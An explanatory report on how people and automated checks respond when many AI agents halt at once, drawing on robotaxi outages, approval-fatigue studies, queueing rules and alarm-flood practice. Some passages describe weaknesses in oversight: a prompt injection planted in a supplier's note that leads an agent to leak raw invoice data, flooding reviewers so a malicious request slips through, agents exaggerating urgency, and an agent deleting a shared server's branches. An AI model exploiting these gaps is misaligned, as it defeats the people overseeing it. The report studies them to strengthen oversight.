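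The other remedies concern the people who respond. Waymo told the supervisors that it had given its hotline dispatchers more training and created a kind of triage system for operational problems. It would not say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond. Mahmood concluded that Waymo needed more staff and a much larger workforce to call on in an emergency. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its operators are and can reduce the number of available robotaxis when necessary. Waymo hasn't announced a similar rule.

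The blackout marker deals with one shared cause, and others have appeared since. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that heavy rain flooded streets in the city on 18 November 2026, and several Waymos got stuck and held up traffic. This time, Waymo says it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 am (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). Waymo seems to have learned from the blackout, although a storm is easier to prepare for than a substation fire because it can be forecast.

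### When the cars can't reach anyone

A worse failure happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when more than 100 robotaxis run by the internet company Baidu stopped in the road. Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes a passenger whose screen showed that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button, was told that help was on its way, and eventually got out alone. Local media reported that other passengers were stuck for nearly two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

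凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese article written a hundred days later, reports that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud service and stopped where they were as a precaution. Baidu hadn't published a cause by early September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the service had partly restarted on quieter suburban roads. If the lost connection was the cause, a larger team of remote assistants wouldn't have helped, because the cars couldn't reach them. Baidu needed people on the road at a hundred places at once. A draft Chinese safety standard completed in June requires a car to handle such a situation with its own systems when remote help fails.

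### Should large fleets need extra permits?

Within days of the San Francisco blackout, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, called for robotaxi companies to need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, and to show that they can handle large-scale failures. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Cummings also called for federal rules that guarantee backup remote operators, and Koopman warned that an earthquake would have been a much harder test.

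Waymo doesn't seem to have answered them directly. It came closest in its January filing, where it argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator's new rules to address. It wrote that its cars had recognised dead signals correctly in the vast majority of cases and that it had already identified improvements.

This misses the point of the proposal. Koopman and Cummings are worried about what happens when hundreds of cars need help together. A high success rate per crossing is evidence that one Waymo can cross a dark intersection, but not that the company can help hundreds at once. Fleet size is a crude trigger for a permit, however, since 500 cars with three assistants may be a greater risk than 3,000 with 70. A regulator could instead ask each company to demonstrate, in a simulation or a drill, how long the last car would wait if every car in a city asked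 for help at once.

Any such rule would need figures that the companies prefer not to release. Waymo at first told the regulator that even its count of stoppages was confidential, then released it three weeks later. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to say how often their vehicles need remote help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Without that rate, a regulator can't tell from the number of assistants whether a team is large enough.

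### From cars to software agents

The blackout supports the claim that copies of one program will ask for help at the same time when they meet the same problem. It also shows how a cautious rule can become dangerous as a fleet grows, even if the rule stays the same. Both points seem likely to hold for software agents, because a company can add agents much faster than Waymo can add cars.

Waymo's problem was easier in several ways than responding to many halted AI agents. If every assistant on duty had been available, Waymo would have had about one for every 12 cars in the blackout area. Each question needed only a glance and a yes or no, with no long record to read first. The cars' questions were also plainly the same. Agents that halt because one database has failed may each describe a different symptom, so responders could take longer to notice that one answer would work for all of them.

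On the other hand, a stalled car does harm just by blocking the road, and few halted agents could delay an ambulance. Waymo's figures also measure only speed. The company hasn't disclosed whether its assistants' answers became less accurate as the queue grew, so the blackout provides no evidence of how well people judge under that pressure.

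## How well do people judge when requests keep coming?

A responder can answer a halted agent too late or answer it badly. Mean wait measures only the delay, so a team could keep it very low by approving every request at a glance.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes what is probably the largest test of how carefully people answer coding agents. The post announced that a classifier, a program that checks each command, would replace most permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though the command never ran.

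The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, about one in twenty, so a person checking behind it would have added very little.

People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Even early on, five testers in six approved the command, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures, though it is the obvious explanation for the decline.

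The experiment may exaggerate how careless people are with their own work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and someone who approves a destructive command in a test environment may reasonably assume that it doesn't matter. Anthropic was also testing its own product and published the results when it made that product the default. It gives no false-positive rate for the classifier in this experiment, even though a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

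The decline from 17 to 5 per cent may also partly reflect differences between the testers. People who click through prompts quickly may reach their fiftieth sooner, so the late group could contain more hasty testers. Showing the dangerous prompt at random times would reduce this problem, but Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show it.

Some evidence from real work points the same way as the experiment. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. However, a model graded the sessions, and users who turned the classifier on may have differed from those who didn't.

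### Prompts and plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Such a high rate can be consistent with careful review. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who cared only about danger would approve 99.9 per cent. More tellingly, users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for prompts, so they evidently do object when a request gives them a reason to.

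A plan describes what the agent intends to do, and the user who set the task usually has an opinion about it. A prompt interrupts the work for a decision on a single command. Some of the gap between responses to plans and prompts has nothing to do with care, since rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a different one. But Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that planning together with the agent was one of their four main forms of oversight. However, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, which gives them a reason to skim the prompts that follow.

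Many prompts leave out information a person needs to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 31 of them the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the file.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much better people judge requests when the permission prompt tells them more. In one example, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. Nothing in that request looks wrong, because the problem occurred several steps earlier.

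The experiment had 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four kinds of prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
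| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further, but the adjusted difference between the last two rows was 7.9 points, with a range that included no effect. The statement didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved seven unsafe requests out of 30 with or without it.

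However, the version that stated the consequence took twice as long to answer as the short description, and participants rated it as much more demanding. A company that improved its prompts this way would need about twice as many responders, unless it also sent them fewer requests.

People can decide faster when the consequences are familiar. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. The 34 participants who decided on every action read plain-language descriptions, blocked these seven actions 59.6 per cent of the time and spent about eight seconds on each prompt. They didn't all see the same things as overreach. Thirty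 of them let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

A pull often needs more than a yes or no, and people don't reliably work out what has gone wrong in an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that didn't show. They were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. A responder who joins hours into a task probably starts from a worse position, because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, good approval depends on knowing the agent's goal, plan, current state and past actions.

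### Fatigue or rarity?

Psychologists have studied how attention fades since the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and their performance also dropped after half an hour. Some screening jobs now have mandatory breaks because of such findings.

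But most of the research took place in laboratories. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) counted 608 indexed studies of the effect, only four of them in real working conditions. Two of those four found no decline. They then examined the work of 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The share of cancers the experts found didn't fall as they read 200 women's mammograms without a proper break, which took most of them more than two hours.

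The experts did call back fewer women for further tests as a session went on. The rate fell from 4.66 per cent at the start to 3.24 per cent by the two-hundredth case, and their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. Someone approving prompts might likewise become quicker and readier to say that all is well. In this study, this change reduced only false alarms, but an earlier study in Norway also found a small fall in detected cancers.

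These experts had years of training, chose their own pace and breaks, and did nothing else while they read. A developer who approves prompts in the middle of other work lacks the last two advantages. A dedicated responder could have all three on an ordinary day, which is a good reason to make responding a separate job, as Toyota does. During a burst of requests, however, the queue sets the pace, not the responder.

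Doctors' computer alerts are closer to permission prompts, because they interrupt other work and are often unnecessary. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 clinicians around New York. A typical clinician accepted about a fifth of reminders about recommended care and almost no drug warnings. Each extra reminder per visit was associated with a 30 per cent lower chance of accepting any one of them, and a rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a further 10 per cent drop. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and new reminders did not lose their effect over the following months. The study doesn't show how many of the ignored alerts were right to ignore, but it suggests that clutter and repetition reduce acceptance more than the amount of work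 does.

Rarity may matter as much as fatigue. When Wolfe and colleagues made the target of a visual search appear in 1 per cent of cases instead of 50, people missed 30 per cent of targets instead of 7, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training doesn't remove the problem, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports it in radiologists and American airport screeners and calls it stubborn. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets turn up in well under 1 per cent of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks. Trust in an agent may have a similar effect. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) tended to become less involved as their confidence in the agent grew.

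The experiments on agents fit this pattern. People caught 14 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, where there was one per session. They caught 45 per cent with the short prompts used by Hossain and colleagues, where half the requests were unsafe, and 60 per cent in Yan's study, where more than a third of the requests were overreach. This is weak evidence because the three studies differ in many other ways. But rarity could also explain why Anthropic's testers did badly from the start, before fatigue could have set in.

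Filtering out harmless requests should save time. If people misjudge requests mainly because dangerous ones are rare, it should also improve their judgment by making danger more common among those that remain. Yan's results don't show that improvement. In one group, a model let eight harmless actions through itself, so participants saw only ten prompts, seven of them for overreach. They approved 46 per cent of the overreach, compared with 40 per cent in the group that saw all 18 prompts. Perhaps they assumed the model had already dealt with anything serious. Eighteen prompts are also too few to tire anyone, so we can't learn much from the test about how filtering affects someone's judgment by their two-hundredth prompt.

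A company can test its own responders by sending them a few harmless requests a week that are made to look dangerous. Airport security routinely inserts simulated threats into its X-ray images, as Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention, and Anthropic's swapped prompt was the same kind of test. The company could then measure the team's catch rate at different queue lengths and at different times in a shift. The tests would also make dangerous-looking requests slightly less rare for responders.

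### A model of a tiring reviewer

Suppose that reviewers do get worse with load. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan simulates what this would mean for a guard that decides which actions to send to a person. He gives the reviewer a reliability of

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(r_{\min},\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

where $\ell$ is the number of actions the guard has already sent, $C$ is the reviewer's capacity and $r_{\min}$, the lowest reliability possible, is 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25. By the forty-fifth review the chance of catching one is 60 per cent, and from the sixty-fifth onwards it is 20 per cent.

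Turan ran this reviewer on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, weighted towards hard cases. A language model scored the less obvious ones for risk, and the guard sent everything above a threshold to the reviewer. A dangerous action could get through if the guard didn't send it to the reviewer or if the tired reviewer approved it.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the guard sends everything |
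|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, sending the reviewer everything is worse than sending about two-thirds. But the safest share is still far above the reviewer's capacity, at 80 reviews for a capacity of 10, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one in five of the dangerous actions that would otherwise go through unseen.

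Turan says that the result follows from the fatigue he assumed, and he didn't fit the curve to any human data. His reviewer never recovers, so 65 reviews in an hour are as tiring as 65 in a week. He also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which matters even more. If a fresh reviewer catches 17 per cent of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, at least 83 per cent get through whatever threshold the guard uses.

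The labels are also uncertain. Turan decided himself which actions were dangerous, then had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.52, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Real people might agree more or less, but if two responders disagree about what is risky, an agent's answer depends on which of them is free.

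Overload can also be deliberate, since an attacker who floods a reviewer with harmless requests makes a malicious one easier to slip through.

### Choosing which cases to hand over

Researchers in a field called learning to defer train programs to decide which cases to handle themselves and which to hand to a person. Most of their methods assume that the person is always available and equally good, but two drop part of that assumption.

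*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that assigns cases to experts and limits how many each can take. DeCCaF learns from past decisions how likely each expert is to be wrong on a given case. It then searches for the assignment of a whole batch that has the lowest expected cost, weighting some mistakes more heavily than others. With teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, it cut the cost of errors by 8.4 per cent on average compared with simpler methods. It needs only one expert's decision on each past case, which a company could take from its ordinary records. But the simulated analysts never tire, so their judgement is as good on the last case within their limit as on the first.

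Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, let the quality change. In their system, FALCON, a person who has handled $\rho$ cases in a run of $L$ has an accuracy of

$$w(\rho)=\begin{cases} w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\hat\rho L}\right)^2 & \text{up to the peak, at } \rho=\hat\rho L\\[2ex] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{\,k(\rho-\bar\rho L)}} & \text{after it}\end{cases}$$

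Accuracy starts at $w_0$, rises to $w_{\text{peak}}$ as the person warms up, and then falls towards $w_{\text{base}}$. The decline is steepest at $\bar\rho L$ cases, and $k$ sets how sharp it is. In a run of 100 cases with one of the paper's example settings, accuracy starts at 90 per cent, peaks near 100 after five cases, and falls to about 85 after 38 cases and 71 after 75.

FALCON uses both the current case and the number of cases already handed to the person, so it can give a hard case to someone fresh and withhold a similar case from someone tired. On four sets of images it was more accurate than four earlier methods, whatever share of the cases went to the person. These people were simulated too, with fatigue curves much like the ones in training, so the results show that such a system can improve accuracy by accounting for fatigue if fatigue works roughly as assumed.

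Both systems also need another way to decide the cases that aren't sent to people. This may be possible for permission prompts, where a classifier can approve or block a command. With a pull, sparing a tired person leaves the agent halted unless an automated responder can answer the pull.

In the imaginary company's burst of 2,000 pulls, each of the 25 responders gives 80 answers over eight hours. If Turan's curve with a capacity of 25 applied here, average reliability would be about 65 per cent, and each person's last 15 answers would be only 20 per cent reliable. Limiting each responder to 25 answers a day would keep every answer at full reliability, but the last agent would wait until the fourth day, even if no new pulls arrived.

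## Which halts should be answered first, and which together?

If 2,000 agents halt at once and the last one waits eight hours, it matters which agent is last. Changing the order of the answers can reduce the damage caused by waiting, though it doesn't reduce the responders' work. Grouping halts does reduce their work, because one answer may release many agents.

### Three rules for one small queue

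Suppose five agents halt within a few seconds of each other and only one responder is free. The table lists the halts in order of arrival, using invented numbers. The cost of delay is what the company loses for each minute an agent stays halted, and the deadline is the latest time a complete answer is still useful.

| Agent | Problem | Time to answer | Cost of delay | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
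| Report | Two sets of sales figures disagree | 10 min | £5 a minute | 60 min |
| Database | A transfer of customer records has stopped halfway, and the online shop is down | 6 min | £12 a minute | 15 min |
| Contract | Two clauses conflict, and the customer is about to sign | 12 min | £3 a minute | 14 min |
| Refund | The name on the card doesn't match the account | 2 min | £3 a minute | 40 min |
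| Purchase | A supplier's discount is about to expire | 5 min | £1 a minute | 18 min |

If the responder answers halts in the order they arrive, they spend ten minutes on the sales figures while the shop is down, and then finish work on the database one minute too late.

Under the c-mu rule, the responder first answers the agent with the highest $c\mu$. Here $c$ is the cost of delay and $\mu$ is one divided by the length of the answer in minutes, so $c\mu$ is the cost of delay divided by the length of the answer. The database agent scores 12/6, or 2. The refund agent scores 1.5, the report agent 0.5, the contract agent 0.25 and the purchase agent 0.2.

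To see why this works, take two neighbours in the queue, $i$ and $j$, whose answers take $t_i$ and $t_j$ minutes. Answering $i$ first keeps $j$ waiting $t_i$ minutes longer, which costs $c_j t_i$. Answering $j$ first costs $c_i t_j$. So $i$ should go first if

$$c_i t_j > c_j t_i, \quad\text{which means}\quad \frac{c_i}{t_i} > \frac{c_j}{t_j}$$

Swapping two neighbouring halts in the queue doesn't change how long any other halt waits. A responder who keeps swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order therefore ends up with the order that causes the least total harm from waiting.

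The third rule is to answer the halt with the earliest deadline first. With one responder and all the halts already waiting, this order meets every deadline if any order can.

| Rule | Order | Deadlines missed | Total cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Report, database, contract, refund, purchase | Database, contract, purchase | £451 |
| c-mu | Database, refund, report, contract, purchase | Contract, purchase | £311 |
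| Earliest deadline | Contract, database, purchase, refund, report | Database, purchase | £525 |

No order can meet every deadline here, because the database and the contract together need 18 minutes and both are due within 15. The earliest-deadline rule works badly because saving the contract takes 12 minutes, which makes two other agents late and leaves the shop down for 18 minutes. The c-mu rule costs least but ignores deadlines, so it loses a discount that five minutes' work would have saved.

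A responder can do better by taking the c-mu order and moving the purchase ahead of the report. Then only the contract is late, and the total cost rises by just £18, to £329. If there is a second responder, they should take the contract straight away.

The c-mu rule has good theoretical support. *Scheduling Jobs with Stochastic Holding Costs* (2021) uses it to minimize the total holding cost of a fixed batch of jobs, and *On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* (2018) notes that it is also optimal for a single server when new jobs keep arriving. The same paper finds that, in a wide range of settings, a system can start with rough estimates of how long each type of job takes and correct them as it goes, and the extra holding cost stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. With several responders the rule is no longer guaranteed to be optimal, but it's still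 a sensible starting point.

The cost of delay is probably the hardest number to obtain. A company can time its answers, but it may not find out for weeks how an hour's delay affected a customer. Still, even rough figures would put the database ahead of the report, which first come, first served fails to do.

### One answer for many agents

People can't rank 2,000 pulls by hand quickly. At 30 seconds each, skimming them would take nearly 17 hours of work, or 40 minutes for a team of 25. If the pulls have one cause, the team should look for it before ranking anything.

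Software can begin by matching each halt's signature, which might include the tool the agent was using, the error it received, the action it was attempting and the time it stopped. If 1,900 agents stop within three minutes with the same error from the same database, those halts probably belong together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving reviewers tools that search, cluster and summarise agents' records. These tools would also help to match halts that agents describe in different words.

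The responders then examine a random sample. If 30 halts out of 2,000 all have the expected cause, there could still be up to about 190 exceptions, at 95 per cent confidence. A sample of 100 lowers that to a little under 60. At six minutes each, 25 responders can examine 100 halts in 24 minutes, which is worthwhile if it replaces the eight hours they would need to answer all 2,000 separately.

Next, somebody makes one decision, such as renewing a password, and applies it to the whole group. It's safer to release 20 agents first, then 200, then the rest, so that a wrong answer affects only a few agents and the repaired database doesn't receive 2,000 requests in the same second. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a monograph by Stephanie Jarmak, warns that retries can add load just when a system has the least capacity. She also wants every pause to have a rule for rejecting stale approvals.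 With a group answer, an agent whose situation has changed since it halted should therefore ask again rather than act on the old answer.

Finally, the team watches the released agents. If one halts again or does something the others don't, the team removes it from the group and answers it separately.

Answering similar-looking halts together is risky because they may need different answers. Suppose 2,000 agents report that they cannot access a database. For 1,940 of them, a password has expired, but a security team cut off the other 60 after suspecting an intrusion. Renewing access for the whole group would undo the security team's decision. A random sample of 100 would probably include about three of the 60, but a responder in a hurry might not recognise them.

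Halts with the same cause can need different answers. If a payment service fails, an agent that hasn't yet sent its payment can try again later, but one that sent the payment and got no confirmation might pay twice if it tries again. The signature should therefore record how far the action had got, and the team should group halts by the answer they need. Waymo's blackout marker avoids most of this difficulty because its cars all need the same narrow question answered.

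### Alarm floods

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have dealt with bursts of alarms for decades. Their control rooms receive alarms from thousands of sensors, and one fault can set off hundreds of alarms. EEMUA's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods*, a short article by a British association of companies that use industrial equipment, describes how the alarms accumulate. Someone realises that part of the process could go wrong and adds an alarm for it. Eventually, so many alarms go off in bad conditions that they become a cause of failure themselves.

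IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) defines an alarm flood as a rate of alarms too high for the operator to manage. It draws its terms from EEMUA 191, a widely used guide to alarm systems, and ISA-18.2, the American standard on the same subject. The usual threshold for a flood is more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator, and the flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

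In steady operation, the target is about one alarm every ten minutes, because an operator needs roughly that long to assess a problem, act and see the process respond. The imaginary company already exceeds this target on an ordinary day, when its 25 responders receive 200 pulls an hour, or about 1.3 each every ten minutes. A burst of 2,000 pulls would give each of them 80 at once, eight times the flood threshold.

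Real plants often exceed the limit by far more than that, so having a standard has evidently not been enough to prevent alarm floods. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares a recommended peak of ten alarms in ten minutes with actual peaks of 180 in petrochemicals, 220 in oil and gas and 350 in power generation.

The best-known example is the explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. Britain's Health and Safety Executive says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion. The official investigation counted 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes, when two operators were on duty. That is about one every five seconds for each operator, so they could hardly have read them all.

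The alarms also did little to help the operators find the cause. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and the screens gave no proper overview of the process. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. More operators might have acknowledged the alarms faster without noticing the valve. Similarly, a team that measures itself by how many pulls it clears could clear AI agents' pulls without finding what caused them.

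The simplest remedy is to have fewer alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests starting with "bad actors", alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily, because fixing a few of them removes much of the load. If that isn't enough, a team of experts reviews the full list and records why each alarm exists. HSE says that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. A company could hold its rules for halting agents to the same standard, since a halt that no responder can act on only lengthens the queue.

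Another remedy is to set priorities in advance. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of EEMUA 191, covers methods based on the severity of the consequence and the time left before it happens, much like the cost and the deadline in the five-agent example. The recommended mix is about 80 per cent low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. For the imaginary company, that would mean about ten high-priority pulls an hour. A much larger share of high-priority pulls would suggest that the company is in serious trouble or that somebody has set the priorities badly.

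Plants also suppress alarms based on their operating state. If operators shut down a pump on purpose, for example, the system can hide the low-flow alarms that result. With agents, the equivalent is to add later halts to an existing group once somebody has confirmed that the payment service is down. But the system needs accurate information about the plant's state. At Milford Haven, a suppression rule that relied on the valve's displayed position could have hidden a genuine warning.

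An operator can ignore a redundant alarm for good, but an agent stays halted after its pull is suppressed from the screen. Each group of pulls therefore needs a list of its members so that the eventual answer reaches all of them.

### Which cases need a person?

Besides grouping and prioritizing cases, someone has to decide which ones people should see at all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends sorting actions by risk. Automated policy would handle low-risk, reversible actions, and a person would review actions that are irreversible, novel or high-impact, that affect outsiders, or about which the system has low confidence.

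Risk should decide who answers a halt and how carefully, while the deadline and the harm from delay should decide when. An agent that asks whether to delete an old archive can wait a week with almost no harm, although a wrong answer could destroy the only copy. A refund request may be urgent for the customer but easy to correct later. A company that answers every high-risk halt first will make its responders rush the decisions that need the most time.

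Jarmak argues that people catch more misbehaviour when they review selected cases than when they review everything. She relies on an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025) in which models monitored agents that misbehaved covertly. When the system wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless cases, sending people only the cases a monitor had flagged raised the share of misbehaviour caught by about 15 per cent compared with blanket review. She attributes this to blanket review spreading the same attention over more cases.

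That explanation is plausible, and Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer also favoured some selection. But Jarmak gives no figures for reviewers' hours, so the result doesn't show that reviewers catch more for the same effort. The 15 per cent could also be either percentage points or a relative increase, so a catch rate of 40 per cent could have risen to 55 or to 46. Jarmak warns that the gain comes from one comparison at one false-positive rate and may not carry over to ordinary software review. Yan's small experiment with filtered prompts gives slight evidence in the opposite direction.

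Targeting works only if it selects the cases that need a person. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested an agent on 60 possible frauds, and the agent judged 39 correctly. The researchers then tried a rule that sent a case to a person if the agent asked for help or contradicted a fairly confident classifier. The rule selected two cases, and the agent had been wrong on both.

Every case the rule flagged was a mistake, but it missed 19 of the agent's 21 mistakes, and those went through without review. The researchers also devised the rule after looking at the same 60 cases, so it would probably do worse on new ones. To catch missed mistakes, Jarmak recommends having people check a sample of the cases that the monitor did not flag, including types on which it is likely to fail.

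She also suggests that a request that reaches a person should include the outcome at stake, a question answerable in one line, the options, a recommendation and the reason the system can't decide alone. She hasn't measured whether this saves time in her own system. If this format cut a six-minute answer to three, it would double the agent's score under the c-mu rule. The recommendation may be risky, though, because a tired responder can simply accept it.

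### Exaggerated urgency

All these rules depend on honest information about urgency, and agents may supply much of it. A company that trains or selects agents for finishing quickly could easily encourage exaggeration by accident if agents that write "urgent" get answers sooner. An attacker who controls part of what an agent reads could also make a request sound urgent to rush the person deciding.

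The best protection against exaggerated claims of urgency is to calculate urgency from facts the agent can't change, such as whether the shop is down or when the supplier's offer expires. Where that isn't possible, the company can compare an agent's past claims with what happened and discount new ones to match. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) adapts the c-mu rule to queues where a model predicts each job's type and is sometimes wrong. The adapted rule weights the cost of delay by the model's known error rates, and the paper proves that this is optimal in the limit where the servers are almost always busy.

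In the simplest case, the weighted cost of a halt labelled urgent is the average real cost of halts with that label. Suppose a truly urgent halt costs £12 a minute and a routine one £1. If only half the agents that claim urgency are right, each claim counts as £6.50 a minute. If every agent claims urgency and one in ten is right, each claim counts as £2.10 and the label no longer affects the order. Agents then gain nothing by exaggerating, but those with real emergencies lose their place at the front of the queue. The company could prevent this by giving each team that runs agents a fixed number of urgent requests per week, so that wasting one leaves fewer for real emergencies.

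### Halts that nobody reaches

A strict priority rule can leave some agents waiting indefinitely. *Asymptotic Optimality of cμ-Rule for LLM Inference Scheduling under Memory Constraint* (2026) applies the c-mu rule to requests waiting for a language model. When no new requests arrive, the system finishes each class of request before starting the next. If new requests keep arriving in the higher classes, the lowest may never be served. In the five-agent example, 30 refund queries an hour would occupy the responder completely, and nobody would ever answer the report agent.

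One solution is to let the cost of delay rise with time. *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) describes a rule, proposed by Van Mieghem in 1995, that multiplies $\mu$ by the job's current cost of delay instead of a fixed one. If the report agent's cost of delay starts at £5 a minute and rises by £5 for every hour it waits, its score matches that of a new refund query after two hours, after which it goes first. The best possible order isn't known for costs that change this way, but the rule prevents a halt with a steadily rising cost from waiting for ever.

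A halt's priority should rise over time only if further delay would be more harmful. A report needed for tomorrow's meeting becomes more urgent as the meeting approaches, but an agent tidying old files may be no more urgent on its tenth day of waiting than on its first. Raising its priority just because it has waited longer would take responders' time from agents that need it more.

Control rooms track such leftovers separately. They typically call an alarm stale once it has been active for about 24 hours, and the IChemE Safety Centre gives targets of fewer than five or ten stale alarms, depending on the standard. Operators can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time. A company could likewise shelve low-priority halts during a burst. Once a halt is a day old, somebody should answer it, cancel the task or change the rule that made the agent stop.

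## How much can automated responders take over?

Grouping halts by cause can save responders from answering thousands of them separately, but a person still has to decide how to answer each group. An automated responder, which is a rule, classifier or model that answers in a person's place, can take over some of those decisions. The best-documented ones answer permission prompts, so we can learn a lot from them about yes-or-no questions but much less about andon pulls.

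The most useful example is auto mode in Claude Code, because Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design in detail and gives error rates. Auto mode came out on 24 March 2026, according to Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and it is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

### One action through auto mode

In a case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a developer told an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on a server the developer shared with colleagues, picked out those whose names matched a pattern and tried to delete them.

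Claude Code first checks each action against fixed rules. Users can write rules that always allow a kind of action, always refuse it, or always ask a person. Auto mode ignores any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run almost anything, such as one that permits every Python command.

Next, Claude Code lets through actions that only read information and nearly all edits to files inside the project. The developer can review and reverse those edits later. Most other actions, including the command to delete the branches, go to a classifier.

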